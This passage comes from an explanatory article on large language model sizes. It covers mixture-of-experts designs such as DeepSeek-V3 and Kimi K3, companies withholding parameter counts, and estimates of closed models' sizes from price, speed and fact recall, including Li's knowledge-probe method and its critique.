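DeepSeek also changed the balancing method, because a strong balancing loss interferes with learning to predict text. Each expert has an adjustable number, called a bias, that the router adds to its score when picking the top eight. An expert with a score of 0.50 and a bias of −0.02 would rank below one with a score of 0.49 and no bias. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same amount. The bias is not used to weight the experts' outputs. DeepSeek kept only a very weak balancing loss as a safeguard, and no tokens had to skip their experts.

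DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With its active parameters as N, the 6 × N × D rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same data, 18 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. It would probably also have been a better model, so not all of the difference is a saving. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is more informative because DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth as much training compute and was still the stronger base model in DeepSeek's own tests, especially in code and mathematics.

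Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data, so the model cost more than that to develop.

### How sparse should a model be?

The sparsity of an MoE model is the share of its experts that a given token does not use. It is 75% for Mixtral and 97% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding the latter's shared expert. Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) that, for a fixed amount of training compute, loss kept falling as sparsity rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token took less compute and the models could train on more data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five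 compute budgets.

If memory limits the total number of parameters, the best level of sparsity is below the maximum, because a small model that is also very sparse has too few active parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that this best level rises with the total size of the model and falls as the compute budget grows. An MoE model may still be a better choice than a dense one under a memory limit, because it uses less compute per token and can therefore train on more tokens with the same budget. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) argues that MoE models can be memory efficient.

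At the same training loss, sparse and dense models did equally well on most kinds of task in the Apple study, but the sparser ones were worse at reading comprehension, where Mixtral had also been weak. The researchers suspected that the sparser models did too little computation on each token, and found that writing out intermediate steps helped MoE models more than dense ones. A shortage of training text may also hurt sparse models more, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more to repeated data.

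Researchers have not agreed on a formula for the best design. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes total parameters, active parameters, data and expert size together.

The main drawback of sparsity is that it requires more memory. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that Kimi K3's parameters take up 5.56 terabytes in a 16-bit format, enough to fill 70 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would need about 0.2 terabytes. Moonshot reduced K3's memory requirement to roughly 1.4 terabytes by releasing it in a 4-bit format.

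A company with many users can share the memory an MoE model needs across their conversations. To generate text with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek uses at least 320 GPUs, each holding one expert per layer. A GPU can read an expert's parameters from memory once and apply them to tokens from many conversations. Someone running the model alone needs nearly as much memory for a single conversation. This makes MoE designs most attractive to companies that serve many people, which by 2024 included all the leading developers.

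### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Many later models follow DeepSeek's pattern. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, describes small experts, with or without a shared one, as part of the most common design. The South Korean model A.X K2 closely copies DeepSeek-V3's layout, with 61 layers, 256 experts, 8 active and 1 shared. Its predecessor had 192 experts. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers added 64 more while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion.

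The table shows how the balance between active and total parameters has shifted since Mixtral. The figures for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, a list of MoE models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
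| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |

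The share of parameters active per token fell steeply until 2025 and has since stayed between about 3% and 5% in these models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2 and more than three times as many active ones. Mistral Large 4 has about 21 times as many parameters as Mixtral but uses four times as many per token.

Sources disagree about Kimi K3's active parameter count, which some put at about 50 billion. Moonshot had not disclosed the number when it announced the model, as *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* noted at the time. The company's later technical report gives 104.2 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. The lower figure probably comes from multiplying the model's 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, the fraction of its experts that K3 uses for each token, which gives exactly 50 billion. That calculation assumes that all the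 parameters belong to experts, so it leaves out most of the attention parameters and other parts that every token uses.

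## How large are the models whose makers do not say?

Anyone can download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4-Pro and count the parameters. OpenAI's leading models run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, so their size is public only if OpenAI publishes it. In 2020, the company disclosed the number of layers and the width of every version of GPT-3. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included many test results but omitted the model's size and any details of the hardware, training compute or dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding them.

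### The reports about GPT-4

Ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor put it at 1 trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with the story (Thompson, *GPT-4*, 2023). In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a figure of about 1.8 trillion. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 layers and 16 experts, each with about 111 billion parameters across all the layers, with two experts processing each token. The numbers are at least consistent, since 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. They would give GPT-4 at least 222 billion active parameters, about an eighth of the total.

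SemiAnalysis did not accept OpenAI's safety argument, and concluded that the company was keeping the design secret because others could copy it.

In a keynote speech in March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive showed a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took it to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and may well know GPT-4's size, but it could also have taken the number from the leak. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure. Estimates of later models still usually start from 1.8 trillion.

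### Who still publishes a figure

By 2025 Anthropic and Google were also withholding the parameter counts of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Of the 95 notable models it lists for 2025, developers released 80 without the training code and offered 45 through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy of it.

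Some large American companies are exceptions. OpenAI published the size of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b when it released the model. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, according to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on the company's models.

Elon Musk often gives figures for the Grok models of his company xAI. In late 2025 he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those two at 3 trillion, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported. In June 2026 xAI finished training V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. It was about three times the size of the model then in service, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), so that model must have had only about 0.5 trillion. Grok 4.5 was built on V9, as Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private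 Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported. In September Musk gave a figure of 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

If these figures are right, xAI's main model shrank to a sixth of its size and then grew fivefold, all within about a year. But the figures come from an executive's remarks about the company's own products, so they are weaker evidence than a count from a published model.

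### What European regulators may see

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the number of parameters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act's *Annex 12* lists the same two items among the information for companies that build a model into their own products.

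In practice, downstream companies may learn very little. Developers can meet both requirements by signing the EU Code of Practice and filling in its *Model Documentation Form*. The form reserves the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, for the AI Office, which must state a legal basis and a purpose when it asks for the figure and then treat it as confidential. National authorities and downstream providers get only one of eight ranges, and the form gives the public nothing. The highest range is "more than 1 trillion", so DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 would fall in the same range, although K3 is 1.75 times as large.

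### Epoch's database and the flat line

The research group Epoch AI, which carried out the 2022 study of model sizes, keeps a public database of 3,731 AI models. The database includes parameter counts for 2,377 of them (64%) and training compute figures for 38%.

Most of the counts come from the developers. If a developer describes a model's architecture but gives no total, Epoch AI adds up the parameters layer by layer. Epoch's *Estimation* applies this method to the original Transformer of 2017 and gets 210 million parameters, compared with the 213 million its designers reported. The method doesn't work for GPT-5 or Claude, because nobody outside the companies knows how many layers those models have.

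Epoch attaches a confidence label to nearly every entry. "Confident" means a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31. Each model has one label covering its parameters, training compute and dataset size, and the label reflects the least certain of them, which is usually compute. An exact parameter count can therefore be labeled "Speculative" if Epoch had to guess the compute. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, since its compute estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Where the parameter count itself is speculative, an entry of 1 trillion has a 90% range of about 32 billion to 31 trillion.

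The AI Index used a copy of this database from 12 February 2026 and found that reported parameter counts rose until 2022, then stayed near 1 trillion for three years. That level is only rough, because the same report puts Grok 4 at nearly 90 times the size of a 32-billion-parameter model, or almost 3 trillion parameters.

Stanford HAI warns that the flat line probably understates the real growth in model size. The chart includes only models whose developers disclose their sizes, and the companies that spend the most on training, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer do.

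Training compute, which researchers can estimate from hardware and other evidence, has kept rising. This makes growth in model size plausible but does not prove it, since a company can instead use all the extra compute to train a model of the same size on more data.

The plateau has ended among developers that still publish parameter counts. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, both came out after Epoch's data was copied.

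### Estimating size from price and speed

Companies that don't disclose a model's size still have to publish its price, and anyone can measure how fast it responds. Both depend on size because the GPUs must read the active parameters from memory and compute with them to produce each token, so a larger model is slower or needs more hardware. Erdil used this relationship in December 2024 to estimate the sizes of two leading models.

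| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed report) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |

For GPT-4o, Erdil used an internal Epoch model of what it costs to run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. For each size, it gives the cost per token at a given speed. OpenAI would need a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 to serve users comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second and still make a profit at $10. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion parameters. Erdil rounded this to 200 billion and said the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

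The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is looser. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic could perhaps have served a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but only at break-even. Erdil assumed the company charged well above cost, which implies a smaller model. Sonnet also hardly slowed down when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long. Given both points, Erdil called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

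Both figures depend on the leaked size of GPT-4. If Semafor's 1 trillion was right, the same reasoning would give GPT-4o about 125 billion parameters. Both figures also assume that the newer models are scaled-down copies of GPT-4, with the same share of active parameters. But speed and price depend mostly on active parameters, and by the end of 2024 DeepSeek-V3 used only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, less than half of GPT-4's reported share. If GPT-4o was similarly sparse, it could have had well over 200 billion parameters in total and still been as fast and cheap.

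Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Those models came out in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their sizes, so the forecast cannot be checked. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 supports it, but covers only one company's models.

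Erdil's other forecast gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow by less than a factor of 10 over the three years after that generation appeared, a period that runs until 2028. Tenfold growth from a model slightly larger than GPT-4 would mean a model of about 20 trillion parameters. The largest figure any of these companies has announced is Musk's 6 trillion for Grok 5. This forecast may also be impossible to score unless companies start publishing parameter counts again.

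### Estimating size from what a model knows

In 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried instead to estimate models' sizes from how many obscure facts they could recall. Unlike the answer to a sum, the year a little-known museum opened can't be worked out, so a model can recall it only if it is stored in the model's parameters. Each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, so the number of such facts a model recalls should give some indication of its size, regardless of its price or the hardware it runs on.

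Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, with 200 in each. Many ask for founding dates or for the research field of a particular computer scientist. Li used six models of increasing size to set the levels, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to level 4, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Level 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

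In the first version, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point, while "I don't know" scored 0. Li tested 89 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points to the score, and a model with 1 trillion parameters should score about 57%. The line fits the open-weight models well (R² = 0.917). Li used the same line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5's score corresponded to 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion.

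For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlated more strongly with total parameters (R² of 0.79) than with active parameters (R² of 0.51). The method therefore complements Erdil's, which mainly reflects active parameters.

Using the line to estimate size from a score also magnifies small errors. If a closed model's score is 5 points too high, its estimated size more than doubles. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also an extrapolation, at six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

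The figure of 9.7 trillion spread quickly on social media. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then reran Li's code and found two faults. One was that the code raised every negative score on a level to zero, although Li had written that scores could fall below zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more and get more wrong. Their higher scores made the line relating score to size too flat, so a modest lead on the test produced an enormous difference in estimated size. Ten more points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 in Li's version and by 2.3 without the adjustment.

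Some of the questions were also faulty. Sturgeon and Chan removed 131 of them, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two people with a substantial publication record. One question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, and Li's answer was out of date because newer surveys indicate that a different mountain is higher.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan warned readers not to trust this number either, and presented it as evidence that the method's results depend too heavily on scoring choices.

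The corrected method's estimates also appear imprecise for models of known size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both have 671 billion parameters, but the method gave 564 billion for one and 760 billion for the other. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the corrected method gave 680 billion and Li's original version gave 3.1 trillion.

Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days and that nobody had reviewed the work before its release. Li then tried various combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li had originally chosen the settings that best fitted the open-weight models, but that fit is an unreliable guide to the size of closed models. Sturgeon and Chan found that a smaller penalty for wrong answers fitted the open-weight models even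 better and gave much lower estimates for the closed ones.

Li found that newer open-weight models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although they do much better on reasoning tests. This finding held up in every check. If models had become better at storing facts, a line fitted partly to older models would overestimate the size of new ones.

In a revised paper, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the adjustment no longer matters. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, fitted the line to 93 models and reported ranges as the main result. The revision leaves out Google's Gemini 3 models because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped set the difficulty levels and so scored too well. The first version had estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's size at 41 trillion parameters.

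| Model | Li's first version | Sturgeon and Chan | Li's revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2–29) | 1.5 trillion (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion (1.4–12) | 1.3 trillion (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 trillion (0.61–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion (1.3–12) | 1.1 trillion (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 trillion (0.23–2.4) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.54 trillion (0.18–1.6) | 0.77 trillion (0.14–4.4) | 0.69 trillion (0.22–2.2) |

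The numbers in brackets are 90% intervals, in trillions of parameters. The intervals for GPT-5 include values well below and well above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion, so they cannot show whether Erdil's first forecast was right.

Musk's remarks allow a rough check of these estimates. The revised paper gives about 2 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, with intervals from about 0.6 to more than 6 trillion. Musk's figure of 3 trillion falls within them. If Grok 4.20 was the model of about 0.5 trillion that xAI was serving in June 2026, that figure is also consistent with the paper. But the intervals are so wide that this agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

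Dropping the penalty made cautious models look small, because a model that declines to answer now scores the same as one that answers wrongly. Without time to reason, the estimates were about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. The later models refuse to answer much more often, so Li does not think the models shrank and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

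*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also derives lower bounds, by testing how well models have memorised popular texts. One of its two methods is meant only to identify the larger of two models, and the other estimates a parameter count. The bounds for some developers' closed models rise steeply from one generation to the next, while those for other developers' models seem to stay under a ceiling.

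It may also be possible to infer a model's dimensions without testing its knowledge. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the width, number of layers and parameter count of 32 open models using only the kind of access that companies now give their customers. The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the parameter counts were within 53%. That error is much smaller than Li's intervals allow for, but it was measured on models whose sizes are public.
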